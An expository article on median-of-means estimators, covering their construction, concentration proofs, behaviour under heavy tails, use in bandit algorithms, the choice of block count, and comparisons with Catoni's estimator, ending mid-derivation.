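# Median-of-means estimators: robust averaging in statistics, machine learning and deep networks

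## What is the median-of-means, and what problem does it solve?

The median-of-means (MoM) is a method for estimating the mean of a probability distribution from a sample. It splits the data into disjoint blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Statisticians and computer scientists use it when a few extreme values could make the ordinary average very inaccurate, or when the estimate must be accurate with very high probability.

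Some vocabulary first. A *sample* is a list of n data points, which the theory usually takes to be independent draws from one distribution. The *true mean* μ is the value at which the average would settle if one could go on drawing forever. The *sample mean*, or simply the average, is the sum of the n data points divided by n; another sample would give another value. The *variance* σ² is the expected squared distance of a data point from μ, and its square root σ is the *standard deviation*. The *median* of a list is its middle value after sorting. (A list of even length has two middle values, and conventions differ on which to take.)

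A *heavy-tailed* distribution is one in which extreme values are much likelier than under a normal distribution. Usage varies, but in this subject the term mostly means that the variance is finite but higher moments may not be, or that even the variance is infinite. The standard example is the Pareto family, a common model for extreme events. *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Hsu and Sabato, 2013) notes that a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α has finite moments only of orders below α. With α = 2.5, for instance, the variance is finite but the third moment is infinite.

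An *outlier*, by contrast, is a data point that does not come from the distribution of interest, such as a typing error or a reading from a broken sensor. An insurance claim for a burnt-down factory, however large, is a genuine extreme value and not an outlier. Only the genuine extreme carries information about μ, but it is often impossible to tell the two apart from the number alone.

The older standard for judging an estimator is the mean squared error, the expected value of (estimate − μ)². Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prefer to measure accuracy at a stated confidence level, because the expected error can be very different from the typical error. This means choosing a *failure probability* δ, say 1%, and finding the smallest error r such that the estimate lies within r of μ with probability at least 1 − δ.

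### Why the average is fragile

If one of n data points changes by t, their average changes by t/n. Since t can be arbitrarily large, so can the change in the average. In a sample of a million, a single entry that is wrong by a billion moves the average by a thousand.

The average can also go wrong with no outliers anywhere. Suppose the variance is finite and nothing else is known. The average of n independent points has variance σ²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies more than t from its own mean with probability at most its variance divided by t², which here is σ²/(nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the guarantee for the average: with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

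σ/√(nδ).

The dependence on n is fine. The trouble is the δ under the root. For normal data the average has a far better guarantee, σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n), in which δ appears only inside a (natural) logarithm. With σ = 1 and n = 1,000 the two compare like this:

| Failure probability δ | Finite variance only: σ/√(nδ) | Normal data: σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.086 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
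| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.17 |

In general, the average does no better than Chebyshev's inequality guarantees. For example, a distribution that takes the values +a and −a with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, has mean 0 and variance σ² = a²p. If p = δ/n, then a = σ√(n/δ). With probability just under δ, exactly one of the n data points is nonzero, and the average is then off by a/n = σ/√(nδ), which is exactly Chebyshev's bound. (For n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 1%, the nonzero values are about ±316 and turn up on average once in 100,000 draws.) Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved lower bounds that make this failure precise.

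The same paper explains why this weakness went unnoticed for so long. No estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than the average over any family of distributions that includes the normal ones with the largest allowed variance. And if the distribution is fixed while n grows, the central limit theorem makes the average behave as it does for normal data, so asymptotic theory doesn't reveal the weakness. This argument doesn't apply to the bad distribution above, which changes with n and δ. The weakness also appears with less contrived distributions. In Catoni's experiments on mixtures of two or three normal distributions, with samples of 100 to 2,000 points, an alternative estimator narrowed the confidence intervals by more than 25%.

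A failure probability as low as one in a million matters when a single big mistake is unacceptable or, more often, when someone is computing a great many averages and needs all of them to be right at once. In the lecture slides *Mean estimation*, Lugosi identifies the second case as the one where the average's weak guarantee hurts most. Catoni gives the example of choosing 10 parameters out of 100 by comparing the estimated performance of every possible choice. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ choices. To keep the overall failure probability at 5% by adding up the individual ones, we can allow each estimate a failure probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that level, the normal-data guarantee is about 8 times σ/√n, and Chebyshev's is about 19 million times σ/√n.

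### The construction, with an example

Hsu and Sabato write the median-of-means as a three-line algorithm. In the notation used here:

1. Split the n data points at random into K blocks of m = n/K points each. (If K does not divide n, let the block sizes differ by one.)
2. Compute the average of each block, the *block mean*.
3. Return the median of the K block means.

Computing the median-of-means takes one pass through the data plus sorting K numbers. The result is the ordinary average when K = 1, the plain median of the data when K = n, and something between the two for other values of K.

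Suppose an insurer has 15 claims, measured in hundreds of dollars, from a population whose true mean is 6. Most claims are small and a few are much larger. The insurer splits the 15 claims into 5 blocks of 3. Then a clerk mistypes one claim in block 2, entering 10 as 10,000.

| Block | Claims | Block mean | Block mean after the typing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 13 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 10 | 5 | 3,335 |
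| 3 | 3, 2, 16 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 5, 2, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 19 | 8 | 8 |

Before the error, the average of all 15 claims is 6, the plain median is 4 and the median-of-means is 6. After it, the average is 672 and the plain median is still 4. The block means in increasing order are now 4, 6, 7, 8 and 3,335, so the median-of-means is 7.

The error moved block 2's mean from below the middle to above it, which raised the median by one place. The median would have risen no further even if the clerk had typed ten billion. An outlier spoils only the block it falls in, so the method works as long as a clear majority of blocks have no outliers.

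The average would mislead even if the 10,000 were a genuine claim. Claims are never negative and their true mean is 6, so at most 6 in every 10,000 claims can be for 10,000 or more. In this sample, one claim in 15 happens to be that large, and the average gives it the full weight of 1/15.

The example is favorable, and a different split would give a different answer. The split must not depend on the values. If the insurer sorted the claims before cutting them into blocks, the block means would be 1.3, 2.3, 3.7, 7.7 and 3,345, with a median of 3.7, which is worse than the plain median. Sorting puts the large claims together in two blocks, so the median ignores how large they are. A random split spreads them out, so most block means may reflect both small and large claims.

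### Why the plain median will not do

The typing error did not change the plain median, but we still need blocks because the median was already wrong before the error. It was 4, and the true mean is 6. More data would not help, because the median of a larger sample converges to the median of the distribution, which differs from the mean when the data are skewed. For example, the Pareto distribution with shape 2.5 and smallest value 1 has a mean of 1.67 and a median of 1.32.

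Many problems require the mean itself. An insurer's total payout, for example, is the number of claims times the mean claim, so an insurer that charges each customer for the median claim can go bankrupt if the median is lower than the mean. Catoni uses this need for the mean to distinguish the problem from classical robust statistics, which usually assumes that the data come from a distribution close to a known family and can therefore replace the mean with another measure of centre. Without an assumption such as symmetry, that measure will generally differ from the mean.

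Averaging within blocks fixes this. The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. A block mean has true mean μ and standard deviation σ/√m, so, as Lugosi and Mendelson point out, the median of its distribution lies within σ/√m of μ. Larger blocks bring that median closer to μ. Having more blocks makes the sample median of the block means more likely to land near the median of their distribution, but with a fixed amount of data, more blocks means smaller ones. Choosing a number of blocks proportional to log(1/δ) balances these two effects and gives an error of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with finite variance, the same form as for normal data.

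Older methods also limit the effect of extreme values. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest data points before averaging, and the winsorised mean replaces them with less extreme values. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, object that these techniques often produce significant bias. That is a fair concern for skewed data, where large values legitimately raise the mean. Still, dropping the largest and smallest claims from the mistyped list gives 6.1, which beats the median-of-means in this example, so the trimmed mean is a serious alternative.

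### From usually right to almost always right

The median-of-means is one case of a trick that works for more than averages. Suppose a randomised procedure returns a number within some tolerance of the right answer with probability 3/4, and otherwise fails. If we run it several times independently and take the median of the results, the median can fail only if at least half of the runs fail, because otherwise the bad results on either side are too few to reach the middle. A single run fails with probability 25%, the median of 5 runs with probability at most about 10%, and the median of 15 runs with probability at most 1.7%.

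*Instance-optimal estimation of L2-norm* (2026) states that if each result is good with probability at least 2/3, the median of q results is good with probability at least 1 − δ when q ≥ 18 ln(1/δ). For a failure probability of one in a million, 249 runs are enough, and twice as many are enough for one in a trillion. The starting probability can be any fixed number above 1/2. Averaging the runs would not work, because a bad run can return any value, and one extreme value would make the average badly wrong.

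At least three groups of researchers arrived at versions of this idea, in different fields. Hsu and Sabato trace it to page 243 of a 1983 textbook by Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin on optimisation, the search for the point at which a function is smallest. That version worked for any objects with a distance between them, not just numbers, but the user had to know in advance how close a good candidate would be to the target. The name came only with later rediscoveries, according to *Solving Stochastic Fixed-Point Equations with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, 2026). That paper describes the estimator as a way of "boosting" a weak estimator with an overhead logarithmic in 1/δ, and its own algorithm still uses the median-of-means at the start of every stage.

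Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used the median in 1986 for *approximate counting*, the problem of estimating how many objects exist when there are too many to list. One example is counting the matchings in a graph, which are sets of edges that share no endpoints. In his textbook chapter *Sampling and counting*, Jerrum removes the graph's edges one at a time. Each removal leaves between half and all of the matchings, and he estimates the fraction by sampling random matchings and averaging. Multiplying the estimated fractions and inverting the product gives an estimate of the count. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that this estimate is within the desired tolerance with probability at least 3/4. To raise the probability to 1 − δ, Jerrum and Sinclair (1989), in *Approximating the Permanent*, run such an algorithm a number of times proportional to log(1/δ) and take the median,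 crediting the step to a lemma in the 1986 paper.

The data-stream version is the closest to the modern estimator. In *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*, Alon, Matias and Szegedy (1996) wanted to summarise a long sequence of items in one pass, using very little memory. One quantity they estimated was F₂, the sum of the squared item counts, which measures how unevenly the items are distributed. Their algorithm assigns every possible item a random sign, +1 or −1, and keeps a running total of the signs of the items it reads. The square of the final total has expected value F₂ and variance at most 2F₂². A single total is too noisy to be useful, so the algorithm keeps many totals with separate random signs and averages their squares in groups of 16/λ², where λ is the allowed relative error (1,600 totals per group for an error of 10%). By Chebyshev's inequality, each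 group average has a relative error above λ with probability at most 1/8. The algorithm outputs the median of the group averages, and the number of groups grows only with log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

In these counting and data-stream algorithms, the randomness comes from the algorithm's own random choices, so anyone who wants more confidence can use more runs or more memory. A statistician, however, has a fixed sample of n points and must split it into K blocks to get the K "runs". Each block mean therefore has a standard deviation √K times that of the full average.

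### Loss and empirical-risk minimisation

Machine learning depends on averages. A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. For a model f that predicts a number y from an input x, a common choice is the squared error (f(x) − y)². The *expected loss*, or *risk*, is the mean loss over the distribution from which the examples come, and a good model has a small expected loss. Nobody can compute the expected loss, because the distribution is unknown. The usual approach is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on the n training examples. This is *empirical-risk minimisation* (ERM), and the ordinary training of a neural network is an approximate form of it.

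The sample mean is itself an instance of ERM. Suppose the model is a single constant c, used as the prediction for every data point, and the loss is squared error. The c with the lowest average loss is then the average of the data. On the 15 mistyped claims, ERM therefore chooses c = 672, which is off by more than 650 on 14 of them, because a squared error of nearly 100 million on the remaining claim outweighs all the others. A neural network is far more flexible than a single constant, but its training loss is also an average, so one example with an enormous loss can distort the fit in the same way. ERM also compares a huge number of averages, one for every model under consideration, and this is where the average's weak guarantee does the most harm.

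## Why does it stay close to the true mean when data are heavy-tailed?

A genuine extreme value affects only the block it falls in, just as an outlier does. In the earlier example of 1,000 data points that are almost always 0 and very rarely ±316, a single 316 moves the average 0.32 away from the true mean of 0. If we split the same sample into 40 blocks of 25, 39 of the block means are 0, so the median of all 40 is also 0.

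With real data, every block mean has some error, and a few may have large errors. Still, a finite variance is enough to prove that the median of the block means is rarely far from the true mean.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the n data points are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that they divide evenly into K blocks of m. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the median-of-means estimate differs from μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most exp(−K/8).

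1. *Each block is probably good.* A block mean has variance σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most (σ²/m)/(4σ²/m) = 1/4. Call a block that misses by this much "bad".
2. *The median fails only if at least half the blocks are bad.* If the median lies above μ + 2σ/√m, then so do at least half of the block means. The same holds below μ − 2σ/√m.
3. *Half the blocks are rarely bad at once.* The blocks share no data, so they go bad independently of each other, and on average at most K/4 of them do. A failure therefore needs at least K/4 more bad blocks than expected. Hoeffding's inequality covers exactly this situation: a sum of K independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, exceeds its expected value by s or more with probability at most exp(−2s²/K). Putting in s = K/4 gives exp(−K/8).

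To bring the failure probability down to δ, choose K = ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since m = n/K, the error is then at most 2σ√(K/n). Apart from the rounding of K, this equals

σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

Adding about 18 blocks cuts the bound on the failure probability, δ, by a factor of ten. The corresponding guarantee for the average has 1/δ in place of the 32 log(1/δ) in the median-of-means guarantee.

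The proof doesn't require symmetry or any moments beyond the variance. We need δ to choose K, but we can compute the estimate without knowing σ, which we need only to calculate the error bound. The argument also doesn't depend on why a block is bad, so the estimator can tolerate some corrupted data. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) proves a similar bound with an extra term of order σ√ε when a fraction ε of the points is corrupted.

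### What the guarantee is worth

The table compares the two guarantees on samples of about 1,100 points, with sizes chosen so that the blocks come out even.

| Failure probability δ | Blocks K | Block size m | Median-of-means: 2σ/√m | Average, by Chebyshev: σ/√(nδ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 30 | 0.37σ | 0.30σ |
| 0.1% | 56 | 20 | 0.45σ | 0.95σ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111 | 10 | 0.63σ | 30σ |

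At a failure probability of δ = 1%, the average has the better guarantee. The two guarantees are equal when 32 log(1/δ) = 1/δ, which happens near δ = 0.006 for any n and σ. For smaller δ, the median-of-means has the better guarantee, and the gap soon becomes very large. The theorem therefore doesn't help someone who needs only a single estimate at 95% confidence.

The theorem helps when many estimates must all be accurate at once, as in derivative-free optimisation, which searches for a function's lowest point using only its values, which may be noisy. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (Liu and Roberts, 2026) studies methods that fit a simple surface through several points at each step and need an accurate value at every point. Fitting a full quadratic surface in 20 variables takes 231 points. For all 231 values to be within r of the truth with probability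 90%, each may fail with probability of only about 0.00046. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees this with about 2,200σ²/r² noisy evaluations per point if we average them, while the theorem above guarantees it with about 250σ²/r² if we take the median-of-means.

These sample sizes are sufficient, and the difference in practice can be much smaller. In Liu and Roberts's experiments, which used only five blocks, the average and the robust estimators performed about equally well under normal noise. Differences were also generally small under Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but has finite variance. The robust estimators did better with one degree of freedom, where the mean does not exist.

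The same caution applies to the table. A guarantee must hold for the worst distribution with the given variance, and it describes the worst miss in, say, a thousand samples. Laforgue, Clémençon and Bertail (2019), in *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means*, ran the median-of-means on 5,000 simulated samples of 1,000 points, with δ = 0.001. On normal data the mean squared error was about 0.0015σ², or a typical error of about 0.04σ. The guarantee for that n and δ is 0.47σ, about twelve times as large. Part of the gap is expected because a one-in-a-thousand miss should be larger than a typical one. If the errors are roughly normal, that miss should be about 0.13σ, and the rest of the gap is slack in the bound.

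In this experiment, however, the average has a mean squared error about 30% lower than that of the median-of-means on the normal data, and also on the Student-t data with three degrees of freedom and the log-normal data (exponentials of normal draws). The average's mean squared error is always σ²/n, so it needs no simulation. The median-of-means is somewhat less accurate on ordinary samples but protects against rare, very bad ones.

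### Why the constant differs from paper to paper

The number 32 comes from the decision to let each block fail with probability 1/4. Suppose we allow a block failure probability p instead, for any p below 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality then puts each block mean within σ/√(pm) of μ with probability at least 1 − p. Hoeffding's inequality requires K = log(1/δ)/(2(1/2 − p)²) blocks. Together they give an error of

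σ√(C log(1/δ)/n), where C = 1/(2p(1/2 − p)²).

Raising p towards 1/2 narrows the margin of error for each block mean but requires many more blocks, so each block must be smaller. At p = 1/4, C = 32. Laforgue and colleagues found the smallest value, C = 27 at p = 1/6, while proving a version of the theorem for averages over pairs of data points. In *Certifying localizable quantum properties with constant sample complexity*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the theorem with C = 27 to calculate how many copies of a quantum state an experimenter has to measure.

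Other choices are common, because authors often care only about the order of the error. *Non-Adaptive 1-Bit Mean Estimation* (2026) lets each block fail with probability 1/16, which would give C ≈ 42 for ordinary block means. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) avoids Hoeffding's inequality and uses only K = ⌈log(1/δ)⌉ blocks. It sets the margin so wide that a block is bad with probability at most 1/(4e²), about 3.4%. The blocks in any particular half are then all bad with probability at most (2e)^(−K). There are at most 2^K ways to choose which blocks are bad, so the median fails with probability at most 2^K × (2e)^(−K) = e^(−K). The paper's stated constant is 8e² ≈ 59, but half of that is an allowance for samples that don't divide evenly into blocks.

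We can also skip these inequalities and compute the probability in step 3 exactly. The number of bad blocks is at worst binomial, like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. For 56 blocks that each fail with probability 1/4, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of 28 or more bad blocks at about 1 in 1,100. The exact figure is about 1 in 20,000. If we use the exact calculation to choose the margin, the guarantee improves a good deal, as this comparison for n = 1,120 and δ = 0.001 shows:

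| Bound on the number of bad blocks | Block failure probability | K | m | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1/4 | 56 | 20 | 0.45σ |
| Hoeffding | 1/6 | 32 | 35 | 0.41σ |
| Counting, as in Devroye and colleagues | 3.4% | 7 | 160 | 0.43σ |
| Exact binomial | 7.7% | 7 | 160 | 0.29σ |

The last two rows describe the same estimator on the same data and differ only in the proof, so the crossing point near δ = 0.006 comes from one particular bound. With the exact calculation, five blocks of 222 points have a guarantee of 0.21σ at δ = 1%, which is tighter than the average's 0.30σ. With three blocks, the guarantee matches the average's at about δ = 4%. The method's advantage is still at high confidence, but that can mean 97% rather than 99.4%.

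### When the variance is infinite

Some distributions are so heavy-tailed that σ is infinite, and then the theorem above gives no useful bound. The method still works if M, the expected value of |X − μ|^(1+α), is finite for some α between 0 and 1. When α = 1, M is the variance. A Pareto distribution with shape 1.6 has infinite variance but satisfies the condition with α = 1/2.

Only the first step of the proof needs to change, because Chebyshev's inequality requires a variance. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, replace it with a truncation argument. To move a mean of m points by t on its own, a single point has to lie at least mt away from μ. So they treat the points beyond that distance separately from the rest:

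- The chance that any of the m points lies farther out than mt is at most m × M/(mt)^(1+α) = M/(m^α t^(1+α)).
- The points within that distance do have a finite variance, at most M(mt)^(1−α). Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that they move the mean by more than t, and the bound comes to M/(m^α t^(1+α)) again.
- Leaving out the far points shifts the expected value slightly. Allowing for the shift adds at most the same amount once more.

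A block mean therefore misses μ by more than t with probability at most 3M/(m^α t^(1+α)). Choose t to make this 1/4, and steps 2 and 3 go through as before. With K = 8 log(1/δ) blocks, and again ignoring rounding, the error is at most

(12M)^(1/(1+α)) × (8 log(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 1 this has the familiar form σ√(log(1/δ)/n), with a constant of 96 under the root in place of 32, since the truncation argument is cruder than Chebyshev's inequality.

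As α falls, extra data help less. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data when α = 1, 8 times as much when α = 1/2, and 2,048 times as much when α = 0.1. The average's guarantee, (3M/(δn^α))^(1/(1+α)), improves just as slowly with n and still grows as a power of 1/δ. Bubeck and colleagues give a two-valued distribution on which the average errs by that much, up to a constant factor. With α = 1/2, M = 1 and a million data points, the guarantee at δ = 0.001 is 0.20 for the median-of-means and 2.1 for the average. At δ = 0.000001, the guarantees are 0.25 and about 208, respectively.

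Could a cleverer estimator recover the 1/√n rate? Devroye and colleagues prove that none can. In simplified form, their argument compares two distributions. One takes the value c with a small probability q, and the other takes the value −c with probability q. Otherwise both give 0. Their means are qc and −qc. Now choose q so that all n data points are 0 with probability δ, which takes a q of about log(1/δ)/n. A sample of nothing but zeros contains no hint of which distribution it came from, so an estimator must give the same answer in both cases. That answer is at least qc away from one of the two means. Since M is close to qc^(1+α), the unavoidable error qc is about

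M^(1/(1+α)) × (log(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)).

This lower bound matches the median-of-means guarantee up to a constant, so the slow rate is inherent to the problem. With infinite variance, the mean can depend noticeably on values so rare that the sample may contain none of them. With α = 1, the same argument shows that no estimator can do better than order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) for all distributions with finite variance.

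### An early application: bandits with heavy-tailed rewards

Bubeck and colleagues wanted these bounds for the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each round, a player picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from that arm's unknown distribution. The *regret* is the expected reward the player loses by not always choosing the arm with the highest mean. To keep regret low, the player must try each arm just often enough to judge it.

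A popular strategy, the *upper confidence bound*, scores each arm by its estimated mean reward plus a margin of error, and the player picks the arm with the highest score. An arm with few trials has a wide margin, which raises its score, so the player tries it again. The player rarely picks a bad arm once its margin has shrunk.

The margins have to hold over many rounds, so the strategy lowers the allowed failure probability as it goes along. Bubeck and colleagues set it to 1/t² for each estimate in round t, which is one in a hundred million by round 10,000. Suppose the variance σ² is finite and an arm has had 5,000 trials by that round. Using the average and Chebyshev's inequality, its margin would be 141σ, which is useless for comparing arms, while the median-of-means margin would be 0.34σ. The Chebyshev margin in round t is σt/√s after s trials, and since s is at most t, it can never fall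 below σ√t.

A player who uses the median-of-means therefore picks a bad arm for one of three reasons: the best arm's score is too low, the bad arm's estimate is too high, or the bad arm has had too few trials for its margin to be small. The first two become so unlikely that they account for only a constant number of wrong picks. The third stops after a number of trials proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds T. Let Δ be the gap between the bad arm's mean reward and the best arm's. The total regret from that arm is then of order

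(M/Δ)^(1/α) log T.

For finite variance, this regret is σ² log(T)/Δ, which has the same dependence on T and Δ as the best possible regret for bounded rewards. Heavy tails with finite variance therefore increase the regret by only a constant factor. In an earlier analysis by Liu and Zhao, which used the plain average, the regret grew as a power of T. Infinite variance increases the regret by more than a constant factor. With a gap of Δ = 0.1, the factor 1/Δ^(1/α) is 10 for α = 1 and 100 for α = 1/2. Bubeck and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same factor, so no strategy that works well on every such problem can avoid it.

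The strategy works with any estimator that has a suitable error bound, not just the median-of-means. *GROS* (2024), for instance, uses its own way of combining estimates from ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉ groups. Bubeck and colleagues also tried a truncated average, which ignores rewards too far from zero. Its drawback is that adding the same constant to every reward can change which arms the player picks. The median-of-means avoids this problem because it shifts by the same constant as the rewards.

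As Bubeck and colleagues note, the median-of-means estimate needs no known bound on the moments, but the margin in the score contains both M and α. A player who sets M too low gets margins that are too narrow and may abandon the best arm early. Setting M too high is safer, but the player spends longer on bad arms.

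## How many blocks should be used, and can another estimator do better?

The basic theorem sets K = ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉, which suits its proof but may not suit the data. Using more blocks allows a smaller failure probability, but leaves fewer observations in each block. When the data are skewed, the distribution of a small block's mean has a median that differs from μ.

For exponential data with true mean 1, a common model for waiting times, the mean of a block of 10 has a median of about 0.967, so adding more blocks of 10 brings the estimate closer to 0.967 rather than to 1. With a million data points in blocks of 10, the median-of-means would be off by about 0.033, while the average would typically be off by about 0.001.

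Here is how the two kinds of error behave for 10,000 exponential data points:

| Blocks K | Block size m | Offset: distance from the median of a block mean to μ | Random error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0033 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.010 |

Increasing K barely changes the random error, because smaller blocks have noisier means but taking the median of more of them cancels nearly all the added noise. But the offset grows in proportion to K. For most distributions with a finite third moment, it is roughly γσ/(6m) for large m, where the skewness γ is the expected value of (X − μ)³ divided by σ³. Exponential data have γ = 2.

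### From log(1/δ) blocks to √n blocks

The basic theorem misses this cancellation because it allows every block mean the same margin of 2σ/√m, however many blocks there are. This was a problem for Minsker and Strawn, who wanted to give each block to a separate computer in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*. The older bounds called for only five blocks, and so only five computers, at 99% confidence. With √n blocks, those bounds guaranteed an error of order n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

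They proved a better bound for distributions whose third absolute moment ρ, the expected value of |X − μ|³, is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the median-of-means is at most

3σ√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + 1.43 (ρ/σ²)(K/n),

provided that 0.47ρ/(σ³√m) + √(log(4/δ)/(2K)) is at most 0.33. This condition rules out blocks that are too small and a K that is too small for the chosen δ.

The proof counts block means. The median lies below μ + a if more than half of the block means do. If the block means were exactly normal, the expected fraction below μ + a would exceed one half by roughly a constant times a√m/σ. Two things can use up this surplus:

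- The block means are not exactly normal. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the distance between the distribution of an average and a normal distribution, limits the loss to 0.47ρ/(σ³√m).
- The observed fraction can fall short of the expected one by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a shortfall above √(log(4/δ)/(2K)) has probability at most δ/4.

We make *a* large enough to cover both losses by multiplying them by σ/√m and a constant. Because Km = n, the chance term becomes proportional to σ√(log(4/δ)/(2n)), which does not depend on K. The other term becomes proportional to ρ/(σ²m). Since 1/m = K/n, this is the bias term, ρK/(σ²n).

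For the 10,000 exponential data points split into K = 100 blocks, the new bound on the error of the same estimate is 0.096 at δ = 0.1% and 0.079 at δ = 5%. With 100 blocks, the basic theorem guarantees only that the error exceeds 0.2 with probability at most 4 in a million. The new bound is still cautious, because its bias term is 0.035, about ten times the actual offset.

As long as K is at most of order √n, the bias term is at most of order 1/√n, which is also the order of the random error that no estimator can avoid. K then doesn't need to depend on δ. Lugosi and Mendelson point out that with K of order √n, a single estimate is sub-Gaussian for every δ down to about e^(−c√n), where c depends on the distribution. This relies on the assumption about the third moment. If only the moment of order 2 + η is finite, for some η between 0 and 1, the limit on K falls from order √n to order n^(η/(1+η)).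 With a million data points and η = 1/2, the limit is about 100 blocks instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

Minsker and Strawn also simulated data from a skewed Lomax distribution with mean 0.333 and median 0.189. The median error was mostly flat for K below √n, but for larger K, bias was the main source of error.

### What it costs on normal data

When K is large and the offset is negligible, the error of the median-of-means is approximately normal with variance πσ²/(2n), because the median of many normal values has π/2 times the variance of their average. The average of all the data has variance σ²/n, so the median-of-means needs about 57% more data for the same accuracy (π/2 ≈ 1.57). On normal data, fewer blocks require somewhat less extra data, 43% for five blocks and 35% for three.

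Minsker (2022), in *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants*, proved that the same factor applies at high confidence. As the number and size of the blocks both grow, the error bound approaches σ√(π log(2/δ)/n), for a range of δ that depends on the distribution. The basic theorem has 32 in place of π, so most of that 32 comes from looseness in the proof.

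### The limit for every estimator

For finite variance, the earlier argument with two distributions, whose rare values are c and −c, also gives a lower bound with an explicit constant on the error of any estimator. If the sample is all zeros, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n = δ, any estimator is off by at least qc for one of the two distributions. Both have variance σ² = c²q(1 − q), so qc = σ√(q/(1 − q)). Since 1 − q = δ^(1/n), q/(1 − q) equals e^(log(1/δ)/n) − 1, which is at least log(1/δ)/n, so the error is at least σ√(log(1/δ)/n).

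So for every estimator there is a distribution with variance σ² on which it errs by at least σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ.

Normal data raise the lower bound on the constant slightly. Catoni proved that no estimator can have smaller deviations than the average across all normal distributions with a given variance. For small δ, the average's error on normal data is about σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), so the best possible constant in front of σ√(log(1/δ)/n) is √2 ≈ 1.41. The median-of-means achieves √π ≈ 1.77 in good conditions.

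### Why one estimate cannot serve every confidence level

The number of blocks in the basic median-of-means estimator depends on the desired confidence level, so someone who wants 99% confidence and someone who wants 99.9999% get different estimates from the same data. A finite third moment removes this problem, but Devroye and colleagues proved that finite variance alone does not. They showed that no single estimator is then sub-Gaussian at all confidence levels, which would require its error to stay below Lσ√(log(2/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ for every δ, with a fixed constant L.

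Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that uses counts of a rare event. Suppose the counts at the n data points follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and their total has an unknown expected value λ. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a sub-Gaussian estimate of λ may be off by at most L√(λ log(2/δ)).

Suppose the observed total is a large number c. If λ = c, this total is quite common, so an estimator that works at a moderate confidence level must usually give an answer near c. If λ = 1, a total of c is extremely unlikely, with probability about 1/c! up to a constant. But at an extreme confidence level, the estimator can't ignore even an event this rare, and the allowed error is only L√(log(2/δ)), so an answer near c fails. The individual data points don't help, because given a total of c, their distribution is the same for both values of λ. The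 right answer therefore depends on which risk the user wants to guard against, and only δ specifies that.

The proof takes L ≥ 50 and c = L³ + 1. At L = 50 the moderate level is δ ≈ 0.0005 and the extreme one is around e^(−1,560,000), so this particular conflict won't arise in practice. The proof still establishes the principle, and Devroye and colleagues give more general versions. The conflict arises because σ is unknown and may be far smaller than it appears from the sample, not because of heavy tails. Even for tosses of a biased coin with unknown bias, no single estimator is sub-Gaussian at all levels.

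With a little extra information, a single estimator can again work for many values of δ. If σ is known to lie between σ₁ and σ₂, such an estimator exists with a constant proportional to σ₂/σ₁, for δ down to order e^(−n/2). It is also enough for the distribution to be symmetric around its mean, or for a moment above the second to be bounded relative to σ. In the Poisson example with λ = 1, ρ/σ³ is about √n, so Lugosi and Mendelson's condition for a negligible bias term, K ≤ 2σ³√n/ρ, would allow only about two blocks.

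### Catoni's estimator

The average is the number y that solves Σ(Xᵢ − y) = 0, and one huge Xᵢ can dominate this sum. Catoni instead solves

Σ ψ(a(Xᵢ − y)) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(x) = −ψ(−x) for x < 0.

ψ(x) is almost exactly x near zero, so ordinary data points count as they do in the average, but it grows only logarithmically far from zero. The scale a is about √(2 log(2/δ)/(nσ²)). With n = 1,120 and δ = 0.1%, ψ starts to flatten noticeably for points around 8.6σ from the centre.

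This ψ makes the proof work because e^ψ(x) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, and the expected value of that expression involves only the mean and the variance. The usual proof for light-tailed data bounds the expected value of an exponential, which can be infinite for heavy-tailed data. With ψ it is always finite. The result is an error of at most

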